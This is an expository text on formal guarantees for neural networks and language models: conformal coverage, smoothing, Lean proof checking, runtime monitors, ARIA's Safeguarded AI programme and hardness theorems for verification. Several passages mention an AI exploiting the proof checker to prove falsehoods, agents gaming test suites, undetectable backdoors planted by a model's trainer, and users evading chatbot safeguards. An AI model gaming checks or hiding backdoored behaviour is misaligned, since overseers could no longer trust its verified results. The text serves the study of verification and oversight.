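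Coverage of 90% across all patients does not mean 90% for each kind of patient. Suppose that 90% of a hospital's patients are adults and 10% are children, and that the lists contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the adults but only 45% of the children. The overall coverage is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$$

The guarantee holds exactly, although the list is wrong for more than half of the children. If the hospital knows which group matters, it can set a separate threshold from past cases in that group. For 90% coverage it needs at least nine such cases, because with fewer, the rank in the formula is higher than the number of scores. In practice it needs many more for a reliable threshold. No hospital can do this for every possible combination of age, illness and history.

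Wordings can form subgroups too. If all the calibration questions describe outcomes as gains, the coverage guarantee does not extend to questions that describe them as losses. If a developer calibrates each wording separately and gets 90% coverage for both, each wording's prediction set misses the right answer at most 10% of the time, so both sets contain it at least 80% of the time. The two sets therefore share an answer on at least 80% of questions, which is a modest guarantee of consistency. It does not mean that the model's top answer is the same under both wordings, and it applies only to questions that have a right answer.

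Free text needs a different kind of set, because nobody can list every possible answer. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto split a model's answer into separate claims, give each claim a confidence score, and delete those below a threshold. To set the threshold, people check the claims in a set of calibration answers. Each answer's calibration score is the lowest threshold that would have removed all its false claims, and the same rank rule then picks the threshold for new answers. In tests on factual questions and mathematics problems, they could guarantee fully correct answers 80% to 90% of the time while keeping most of the original text. An answer that loses all its claims counts as correct, so the guarantee has to be read together with how much text is left. It also depends on exchangeability, so a threshold set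 on short biographies may not hold for legal advice.

### Replacing the noisy runs with calibration

Park and colleagues use conformal prediction to make smoothing fast enough for systems that need immediate answers. They train a second network to predict, from a clean image, the winning label and its share of the votes under noise. The predicted share may be too high, so they compare it with real votes on calibration images and use the rank rule to find a correction δ. If the network predicts a share of 0.95 and δ is 0.05, the corrected share is 0.90, and with a noise level of 0.5 the radius is again 0.64.

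One run of this network replaces up to 10,000 noisy runs. Its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing's, and after about 100,000 predictions the system had saved as much computation as its preparation required.

But the faster certificate gives a weaker guarantee. In ordinary smoothing, the noise is the only source of chance, so the 99.9% confidence holds for any input, however unusual and whoever chose it. The faster certificate holds with a chosen probability over images drawn from the same population as the calibration set. An image that someone has deliberately altered does not come from that population. The faster certificate also guarantees only that the majority vote would stay the same near the original image. The service returns the second network's label, which could still change.

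## Guarantees built around the network

Some guarantees hold whatever a network has learned, because ordinary code around it enforces them. For example, if an insurer promises that changing only the applicant's name will never change a quote, it can keep that promise for every name by deleting the name before the network runs. The promise is narrow, though, because a postcode may still reveal much of what the name did.

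### Averaging over every order

In the online shop, GPT-4.1 Nano strongly favoured the product it viewed first. A surrounding program can remove such an effect completely. It runs the model on every order of the options, maps each answer back to the option it refers to, and averages:

$$\bar{P}(c) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} P(c \mid \pi)$$

Here P(c | π) is the probability the model gives to option c when the n options appear in order π, and the sum covers all n! orders. Suppose a factory manager asks the model whether to repair or replace a machine, and the model gives more probability to whichever option comes first.

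| Order in the prompt | Repair | Replace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair first | 0.70 | 0.30 | Repair |
| Replace first | 0.45 | 0.55 | Replace |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.425 | Repair |

Being listed first adds 0.125 to either option's score, and averaging the two orders cancels it. The program runs both orders whichever one the user typed, so the result is the same. This requires repeatable runs, since otherwise two users could get slightly different numbers to average. If a model always gives 0.9 to the first option, each option averages 0.5, and the program has to report a tie. Picking the option the user typed first would bring back the order effect.

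Covering every order of four options takes 24 runs, and ten options take more than 3.6 million. Rotating the list so that each option appears once in each position takes n runs for n options, but the exact guarantee then covers only rotations. With four options, the 24 orders fall into six groups of four that are rotations of one another, and the answer may differ between groups.

The argument works for any set of changes that a program can list in full from any starting point. A chess position without pawns or castling rights has eight rotations and reflections, so averaging Leela's evaluations over all eight would remove the discrepancies that Fluri and colleagues found. A program can't list every paraphrase of a question. If it writes ten rewordings, a user who starts from a different wording will get ten others, and the two averages can differ.

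### One standard form

Sorting the options alphabetically also makes the user's order irrelevant, and it takes only one run. However, the model's bias toward the first position remains, though it is now the same for every user. In the example, "repair" comes first alphabetically and wins with 0.70. If someone renamed the other option "new machine", it would move to the front and gain the advantage.

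A program can convert all equivalent inputs to one standard form, as Zhang and colleagues did with their sentence giving the chances of both success and failure. A few lines of code can turn "a 40% chance of failure" into that sentence, because the two chances always add up to 100%. Converting ordinary prose, such as a letter, requires a more capable program, usually another language model, to fill in fields such as income, rent and debts.

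The guarantee then depends on how consistent the converter is. Two wordings that produce the same form get the same decision, so if the converter fills in the form differently for 2% of reworded letters, at most 2% of decisions will change, however sensitive the second network is. But the 2% is a test result, and an applicant can try many wordings to look for one that changes the form.

A converter can also give the same form to cases that differ. If the form has no field for "my loan ends next month", two applicants who differ only in that respect will look identical, though a good loan officer would treat them differently.

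### Rules built into the network or its output

Designers can build a rule into a network's structure so that training cannot break it. GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to some defendants when given their real records but granted it when given worse versions of those records. A network that takes the record as numbers can rule this out if it is monotone, meaning here that its risk score never falls when an input such as the number of past offences rises. One way to ensure this is to allow no negative weights and use only neurons whose output never falls as their input rises. Raising an input then cannot lower the output of any neuron, including the one that produces the risk score.

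This restriction excludes some useful networks. With ReLU neurons and no negative weights, the score can only climb more steeply as an input grows, so it can't rise and then level off. The small network from the explanation of verifiers, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), does level off and never falls, but it has a negative weight. A second kind of neuron, which returns the smaller of 0 and its input, solves the problem:

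$$y = 0.5 + \min\big(0,\ \text{ReLU}(x) - 0.5\big)$$

This gives the same output for every x, and all its weights are positive. (The constants may have either sign.)

A symmetric network ignores the order of its inputs. It applies one small network φ to each item in a list, adds up the results, and passes the total to a second network ρ:

$$y = \rho\big(\varphi(x_1) + \varphi(x_2) + \dots + \varphi(x_n)\big)$$

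A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, except for small rounding differences, which the program can remove by sorting the terms first. A design that uses a sum suits the past claims in an insurance file but not sentences, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but have different meanings.

The program that runs a language model can enforce a format on the output as the model generates it. Before picking each token, the program sets the probability of every token that would break a grammar to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the grammar allows only "yes" and "no", and the model gives 0.3 to "yes", 0.2 to "no" and 0.5 to "It", the start of "It depends". After rescaling, "yes" has 0.6 and "no" has 0.4. A completed answer always fits the grammar, so other software can read it, but the content may still be wrong. In this example, the restriction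 also hides the model's most likely reply, "It depends".

The program can also calculate some answers from others when arithmetic links them. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events are all made up of four ranges of return. A program could ask the model once for the probabilities of those four ranges, instead of asking about each event separately. It could then scale the four probabilities to add up to 1 and calculate the other ten by addition. No Dutch book against the 14 answers would then exist, even if the model had picked its four numbers at random.

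### Checking the answer instead of the model

For some tasks, a program can check each answer and discard the bad ones. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, tests the reasoning against basic logical axioms. The test is the same whoever wrote the proof, so if a model writes 99 bad proofs and one good one, only the good one passes.

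Proof checking also keeps accepted results consistent with one another. If the kernel works correctly and its axioms are consistent, it can't accept proofs of both a statement and its negation, even if the model that found them contradicts itself in conversation.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system found the proof by running a non-public Anthropic model. The result rules out exponential quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs. Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, believed the proof before he understood it because Lean had accepted it and human experts had gone through it (*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, 2026). Some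 of those experts rewrote the argument for human readers in four main steps in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026).

Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) uses the project's own notes to describe what the machine check covered. Two independent implementations of Lean accepted the four final theorems, but a human still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture. No machine checked the accompanying article, and one theorem relies on an earlier result that nobody had translated into Lean.

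The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, formal verification expert Ramana Kumar posted an AI-assisted Lean proof that seemed to refute the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Kumar later found that the same method made Lean accept a proof of "False", from which every statement follows. The kernel had skipped a check on some parameters of nested data types, according to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026). Lean's developers released a fix on the day they received a small example of the bug.

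Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Even so, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses to prove something false. He sees no sign of this so far. Several AI results without a Lean certificate have needed retraction, but no AI result with a certificate has.

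Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives figures for 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with Lean code, and the three papers retracted by mid-November all lacked it. Three cases are weak evidence, since all three would fall in the group without code by chance about one time in six. The way Lean's kernel works is a better reason to trust the proofs it checks.

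Companies now want to check software in the same way. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that several are building AI systems that use Lean to prove that a program behaves as specified. David Dalrymple, who then ran a verification programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof is much harder to game than a set of tests because it has to cover every case, so an agent couldn't get by with special code for the test cases. But someone has to write the specification first, and if it contains a mistake, a program proven to meet it will contain the same mistake. A program that meets its specification may also behave in ways its designers did not foresee.

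No comparable checker exists for advice or open-ended judgement. A program can confirm that a dose lies within a published range or that the sums in a financial plan add up, but no agreed set of rules determines whether a patient should have an operation. A second language model used as the checker would have framing effects of its own.

### A backup that takes over in time

Engineers can let an unverified network control a machine if a simpler controller can always take over in time. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan for ARIA's programme, describes systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. The monitor lets the main controller act only while the backup could still keep the machine safe.

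Take a delivery robot driving towards a wall at speed v. The monitor checks the distance d every τ seconds, the robot can accelerate by at most a, and its brakes slow it by at least b. The network may stay in control as long as

$$d \ \ge\ v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms give the farthest the robot can travel before the next check, and the last gives the distance it would then need to stop. At 10 metres per second, with a = 2, b = 5 and ten checks per second, the total is 1.01 + 10.40 = 11.41 metres. If the wall is 12 metres away, any command from the network is safe until the next check. If it is 11 metres away, the backup brakes and the robot stops within 10 metres. Because the condition allows for the worst command the network could give, the robot never hits the wall.

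The proof depends on its assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. On a wet floor where the brakes can slow the robot at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres to stop. The guarantee also fails if the sensor misjudges the distance or a person steps in front of the robot. ARIA's programme therefore includes work on monitors that check whether new observations still fit the mathematical model.

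The backup also needs a safe state to bring the system to. A robot can simply stop, but the backup for an aircraft has to keep it flying. A chatbot could refuse to answer or pass the user to a human adviser, but nobody knows how to write the condition its monitor would use to detect advice that will do harm.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for powerful AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the robot, the equations of motion are the world model, "never hit the wall" is the specification, and the argument about stopping distance is the certificate.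 The guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't guarantee that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their paper compares AI with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

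Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesis machine, suggested by Dalrymple and colleagues, that works only when a proof puts the risk of harmful use below a limit. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a human body over several years to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Scientists would also need detailed measurements of the body, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain takes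 up 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, likewise calls the biology involved "wildly past the state of the art". Dickson adds that even a valid proof is of little use to customers who can't tell whether it describes the machine in front of them.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, accepted most of Dickson's specific points but not his conclusion. He replied that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones whose safety is provable. He also argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

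That forecast was too cautious, but its error doesn't answer the main objection. Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would soon help with world models and specifications, and theorems in pure mathematics don't need a model of the physical world.

But Dickson's demand for exact simulation is too strong. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model that errs on the side of caution where possible. The robot's monitor works this way, since it needs only a lower limit on the strength of the brakes, not a simulation of the tyres. Similarly, a DNA machine could make only sequences on an approved list. This would require no simulation of the body, but it would also block harmless new research. Dickson's objection is strongest where any limit cautious enough to be safe would make the system useless, which is probably true of much of the advice people want from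 chatbots.

Errors in the world model can also matter more than anything the verifier proves. Suppose the proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model omits something important. The overall limit on the chance of harm is then about one in 1,000, and a tighter proof would hardly change it.

### What the programmes had delivered by 2026

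ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to test these ideas in industry. According to Ammann, who now directs it, the original plan was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems, because it expected general models to acquire the same skills soon. It moved the £18 million budgeted for that work to verification tools.

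ARIA later cancelled a planned second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. By May 2026, Ammann also thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

Much of the work so far is preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects on topics such as probability and specification languages, some closed and others still active. The programme, which ends in late 2027, still aims to produce convincing demonstrations on important real systems.

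Ammann's best working example comes from HACMS, an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter. The proofs covered conventional code, not learned networks, and the effort they require has grown steeply with system size. ARIA hopes that AI can reduce this effort enough to make such proofs practical for larger systems, and Dalrymple's leading candidate was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

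Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people write and inspect these. Its list of open problems includes Dickson's point about customers, that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system they are using.

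## Theorems on why guarantees are hard to obtain

Better tools will eventually supply some of the guarantees that are missing today. Theorems show that others are impossible or hard to obtain, but each theorem rests on assumptions, and engineers can sometimes get the guarantee they want by working on a case where those assumptions don't hold.

### Logic puzzles inside a network

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a counterexample to a specification is in NP, because one run of the network can check a candidate. Computer scientists call the hardest problems in this class NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all, and most experts believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

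The best-known NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some true-or-false variables can make every clause in a list true, where each clause offers three alternatives, such as "a or b or not c". Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such puzzle into a ReLU network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with the alternatives q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

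$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

For each clause, y is 0 if all three alternatives are false and 1 if any are true, since the ReLU keeps it at 1 when two or three are true. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output reaches n only if the inputs solve the puzzle. To prove that the output always stays below n, a verifier would have to show that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT.

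This argument needs inputs of exactly 0 or 1, but a network also accepts the numbers in between. If every input is 0.5, the alternatives in each clause add up to 1.5 and the output reaches n even when the puzzle has no solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with extra neurons that compute

$$\text{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1 + \varepsilon)$$

for a small number ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. At x = 0.5 the result is 0, which meets the requirement, so the extra neurons exclude nothing. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in this part of the proof and repaired them. One simple repair is to require a result of exactly ε, which only the inputs 0 and 1 produce. They also closed a second gap. A counterexample might have had so many digits that nobody could write it down quickly, but they proved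 that a reasonably short one always exists if there is one at all. The theorem itself stands.

A counterexample is easy to check, but a proof that none exists may not be. Most experts believe that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer is quick to check. If they are right, some true properties of networks have no short proof, and the records that let a separate program check a verifier's work must sometimes be very large, however good the verifier is.

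### Small networks that are still hard

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-complete even when the network is restricted to a single hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, because a verifier can then check every combination of neurons being on or off.

Another hope was that networks with few inputs would be easy. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, and within each region it is a simple linear formula, so a verifier can go through the regions one by one. With d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of regions can grow like

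$$n^{(\ell-1)d}$$

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that in general no method can do much better than this, assuming roughly that 3-SAT takes exponential time. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

Even a network with a single input can be hard. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, provided that the network can have many layers. Their construction packs a whole list of true-or-false values into the digits of one number. It writes the number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes

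$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{16} + \frac{1}{64} = 0.453125$$

In the base-4 code, numbers that start with "true" lie between 0.25 and 0.5 and those that start with "false" lie between 0.75 and 1, so the network's output can change gradually between 0.5 and 0.75. Ordinary binary digits would leave no such gap. To read the first digit, the network would have to jump from 0 to 1 as its input passed 0.5, which is impossible because a ReLU network's output is continuous. Another part of the network, only two neurons wide, detects inputs that are not close to a valid code.

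With one neuron per layer, the output can only rise or only fall as the input grows, and verification is easy. Bournez and colleagues leave open the cases of two and three neurons per layer.

### Why many networks are easy anyway

NP-completeness describes how hard verification is for the worst network of each size. The networks in these proofs encode puzzles, and there is no reason to expect a network trained to steer an aircraft to resemble them. On one property, Reluplex needed only about 1,240 case splits for each ACAS Xu network, although the number of possible regions is at least 10^50.

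*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification can remain hard after a little random noise is added to a network's weights, so the hardness does not depend on weights that happen to line up exactly. A noise argument explains why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice despite its slow worst cases, but that argument does not carry over to verification. The proof uses puzzles with m clauses in which either all the clauses can be true together or at least a tenth must be false. It turns these puzzles into networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. Before the noise is added, the network's largest output lies at least m/60 above or below the limit in the specification. The noise moves that output by less than m/100 on average,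 so it almost never changes the right answer.

So no exact verifier is fast on average after such noise for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-complete problems quickly. Soltanalian notes that this does not show typical trained networks are hard to verify.

These theorems also apply only to verifiers that must give a correct yes-or-no answer in every case. A verifier that may answer "unknown" can be both fast and sound, and certified training can produce weights for which the fast methods succeed. A developer who needs an exact answer still cannot know in advance whether a particular proof will finish.

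### Language models and the limits of testing

The theoretical limits are stricter for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that accept or reject a text. They proved that, for a commonly studied class of these transformers, it is undecidable whether a given one accepts at least one text. This means that no program can answer the question correctly for every transformer in the class, however long it runs.

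The proof assumes texts of any length and numbers whose precision can grow with the text. Real models have a maximum length and use a fixed number of bits, and either limit makes the question decidable. But the question is NP-complete if the length limit is n tokens, and it is harder still with a fixed number of bits, since Sälzer and colleagues proved that no program can be fast on every case. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that for one simple type of transformer, in which each attention head looks at a single token, answering the same question can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that there are still no general results identifying broad classes of transformers that a program can always verify.

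A simpler argument shows why a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every text, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out. Suppose a tester has tried all the texts but one and every answer was acceptable. A second model could give the same answers to all those texts and a forbidden answer to the last one. The tester cannot tell the two models apart, so a method that reported "proved" for the first would also report it, falsely, for the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of texts of 20 tokens is

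$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

Random sampling avoids this count but gives a weaker guarantee. Even if it shows that fewer than 0.1% of the 10⁹⁴ texts produce a forbidden answer, nearly 10⁹¹ texts could still produce one. Smoothing also uses only inputs and outputs, yet it certifies infinitely many images from 100,000 runs. This works because the added noise prevents the majority vote from changing abruptly between neighbouring images, and because the guarantee allows a small chance of error. Nothing comparable limits how an ordinary language model answers an untested text.

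The bound also assumes that the set of texts has no structure the verifier can use. If a grammar or a logical rule describes the set, a verifier that can look inside the model may be able to check large groups of texts at once. Testing is further limited when the model's maker is not trustworthy. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can give it hidden behaviours that no practical amount of testing will reveal.

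### The difficulty of checking coherence

Checking whether a model's forecasts agree with one another can be as hard as verifying a network. Suppose a model predicts how Ann, Bob and Carol will vote in a yes-or-no referendum. It gives a probability of 0.9 to each of three statements: Ann and Bob will vote differently, Bob and Carol will vote differently, and Ann and Carol will vote differently. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, so a program that compares forecasts two at a time would find nothing wrong. But the three together are inconsistent, because at least two of the three people must vote the same way, so at most two of the statements can be true. If a bettor sells a ticket on each statement for 0.9, and each ticket pays 1 if its statement is true, the bettor collects 2.7 and pays out at most 2.

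*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* describes the general pattern. A program can check every group of forecasts up to a fixed size, such as three, for consistency in a reasonable time, but checking the whole set at once is NP-complete.

*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies whether, given a list of clauses with stated probabilities, some probability distribution over the possible combinations of true and false fits the whole list. By de Finetti's theorem, this is the same as asking whether the probabilities are coherent (*Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, 2019). *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short argument for why this is hard. If every stated probability is 1, the list is coherent exactly when all the clauses can be true together, and deciding that is the Boolean satisfiability problem.

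Andrews and Sarkar could compute exact scores because their events had few possible outcomes. Four ranges of return give 4 outcomes for one day and 4⁴ = 256 for four days, but 20 days would give about 10¹². Linked questions also made the forecasts worse. Adding joint questions about two stocks raised the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B by 0.0024 per unit staked, slightly more than the entire profit in the one-stock test.

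### Why a perfect imitator depends on wording

Some inconsistency comes from the goal of training. A language model first learns to predict text, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proves that even a perfect predictor could contradict itself when the wording changes. The proof uses a hypothetical body of text by two authors who write equally often. One always asserts a claim and writes formally 80% of the time, while the other always denies it and writes casually 80% of the time.

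A model that perfectly predicts the text of two authors can still give inconsistent probabilities. If the first author writes more formally and is more confident of a claim, the model gives the claim a probability of 0.8 when asked in formal language and 0.2 when asked in casual language. A bettor can then buy, for 0.2, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, sell an identical ticket for 0.8, and keep 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not remove the inconsistency, because the model already predicts that text perfectly.

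Using style to predict text is correct because style is evidence of who wrote it, but a user's style is no evidence of whether the claim is true. The theorem covers only text prediction, and developers can add a penalty for disagreement between wordings, as consistency training does. In the paper's experiments, a penalty based on betting profits made forecasts of statements and their negations about a hundred times less exploitable. Half the runs ended with a model whose probabilities carried no information, until the training also rewarded calibration, which means that probabilities match how often things turn out to be true.

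### No formula for the same meaning

Even an infinitely fast verifier needs a specification, and nobody has written a formal condition for when two texts mean the same thing. The proposal for guaranteed safe AI similarly lacks the formal definition of harm it needs.

Researchers use substitutes for the full set of rewordings that keep a sentence's meaning. Ladner and Althoff replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words. A sentence of ten words with five options for each has almost ten million versions. To avoid listing them all, Ladner and Althoff enclosed the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a region and combined the regions. The resulting set contains every combination, even those where a synonym doesn't suit the sentence, and also points that correspond to no text. It leaves out rewordings that change the word order.

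*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that a perfect substitute would be very hard to build. Suppose a distance measure placed every input closer to all the inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify any new input, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the whole classification task. For example, a program that could always tell which loan applications deserve the same decision could make the decisions itself, given one application known to deserve approval and one known to deserve refusal.

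### When a guarantee covers too much

A larger guarantee can do harm if the distance between inputs doesn't match the difference in their meaning. Consider a program that flags patients' notes when they report a drug allergy, where the distance between two notes is their edit distance in words.

| Note | Edits from the first note | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to penicillin | 0 | Flag |
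| The patient has a penicillin allergy | 4 | Flag |
| The patient is not allergic to penicillin | 1 | No flag |

As with the certificates for edited text, any guarantee wide enough to cover the reworded note also forces the program to flag the negated one. Excluding all notes with an added "not" would fix this example but would also exclude "The patient must not have penicillin because of an allergy", which the program should flag.

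Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the same conflict on handwritten digits. They examined a network with a proof that it labels 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Changes of that size can turn one digit into another. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the limit, and for 88% of them, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit. The network's label matched the one people chose for only 12% of the 50 images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the old label even when the edited image showed a different digit.

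On images that people read as a different digit after the change, an ordinary network with no protection against attacks agreed with people 51% of the time, while five networks designed to be robust agreed between 8% and 27% of the time.

A smaller limit reduces the problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 32/255 can turn a CIFAR-10 photograph of one class into a photograph of another, whereas most certificates for those photographs cover 2/255 or 8/255. But a small limit leaves out many harmless changes, such as moving the picture sideways. Tramèr and colleagues also found that training networks on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, though still less often than the ordinary network did when the limit was large.

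### A model in which robustness costs accuracy

Certified networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) gave a simple model in which no training method can avoid this. The correct label y is either 1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each of which is only slightly related to the label:

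$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

Let p be 95%, d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But if an opponent can change every feature by 0.06, the mean becomes −0.03y and the average's sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the opponent.

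Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier in this model has an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs, its accuracy against the opponent is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate against the opponent. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of ordinary cases, and a classifier with an overall error rate of 1% can get at most a fifth of those wrong. It must therefore follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when they disagree with the strong one. The opponent can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of cases by making the weak features misleading. The classifier is then right in at most 20% of those cases, which is 19% of all cases.

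The proof depends on the two classes overlapping once the opponent has made its changes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues reported that in standard collections of real photographs, images with different labels are generally more than twice the permitted change apart, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust can exist. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed that robust training can reduce accuracy even when such a classifier exists, because there are too few examples to find it, and that additional unlabelled examples can reduce this loss. Certified networks may therefore lose accuracy on photographs because of current methods and limited data, and the theorem does not show that the loss is permanent.

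Tramèr and colleagues changed the model to produce the opposite fault. In their version, the feature that determines the true class is 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, either 1 or −1, almost always matches the class in the tidy data researchers collect but rarely helps elsewhere. A classifier that must withstand changes of up to 0.99 can rely only on the second feature. It scores well on the collected data, even under attack, but ignores the feature that determines the true class. This may explain the digit network's 87%.

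### Smoothing in many dimensions

The radius of a smoothing certificate limits the combined change to all the inputs, measured as Euclidean distance. If each of d colour values changes by the same amount, that distance is √d times the amount. The table shows how small the change to each colour value must be to stay within a radius of 0.64 when every value in the picture changes equally.

| Picture size in pixels | Colour values | Largest change to every value, in steps of 1/255 |
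|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2.9 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1.5 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.4 |

Using a different kind of noise would not remove this effect. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum and colleagues proved that to protect against a fixed change in every value, the standard deviation of the noise must grow in proportion to √d for almost all the values. When d is large enough, the noise hides the picture.

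The theorem assumes that the certificate has to work for every possible network, so a method that also used a particular network's weights might certify more. Larger pictures can also tolerate more noise. Replacing each pixel with four identical ones doubles a picture's width and height, and a classifier can then halve the noise by averaging each group of four. The smoothing procedure can therefore use twice as much noise without making the picture harder to recognise, which doubles the radius and exactly offsets the doubling of √d. The certificates weaken with dimension only to the extent that the additional values carry new information.
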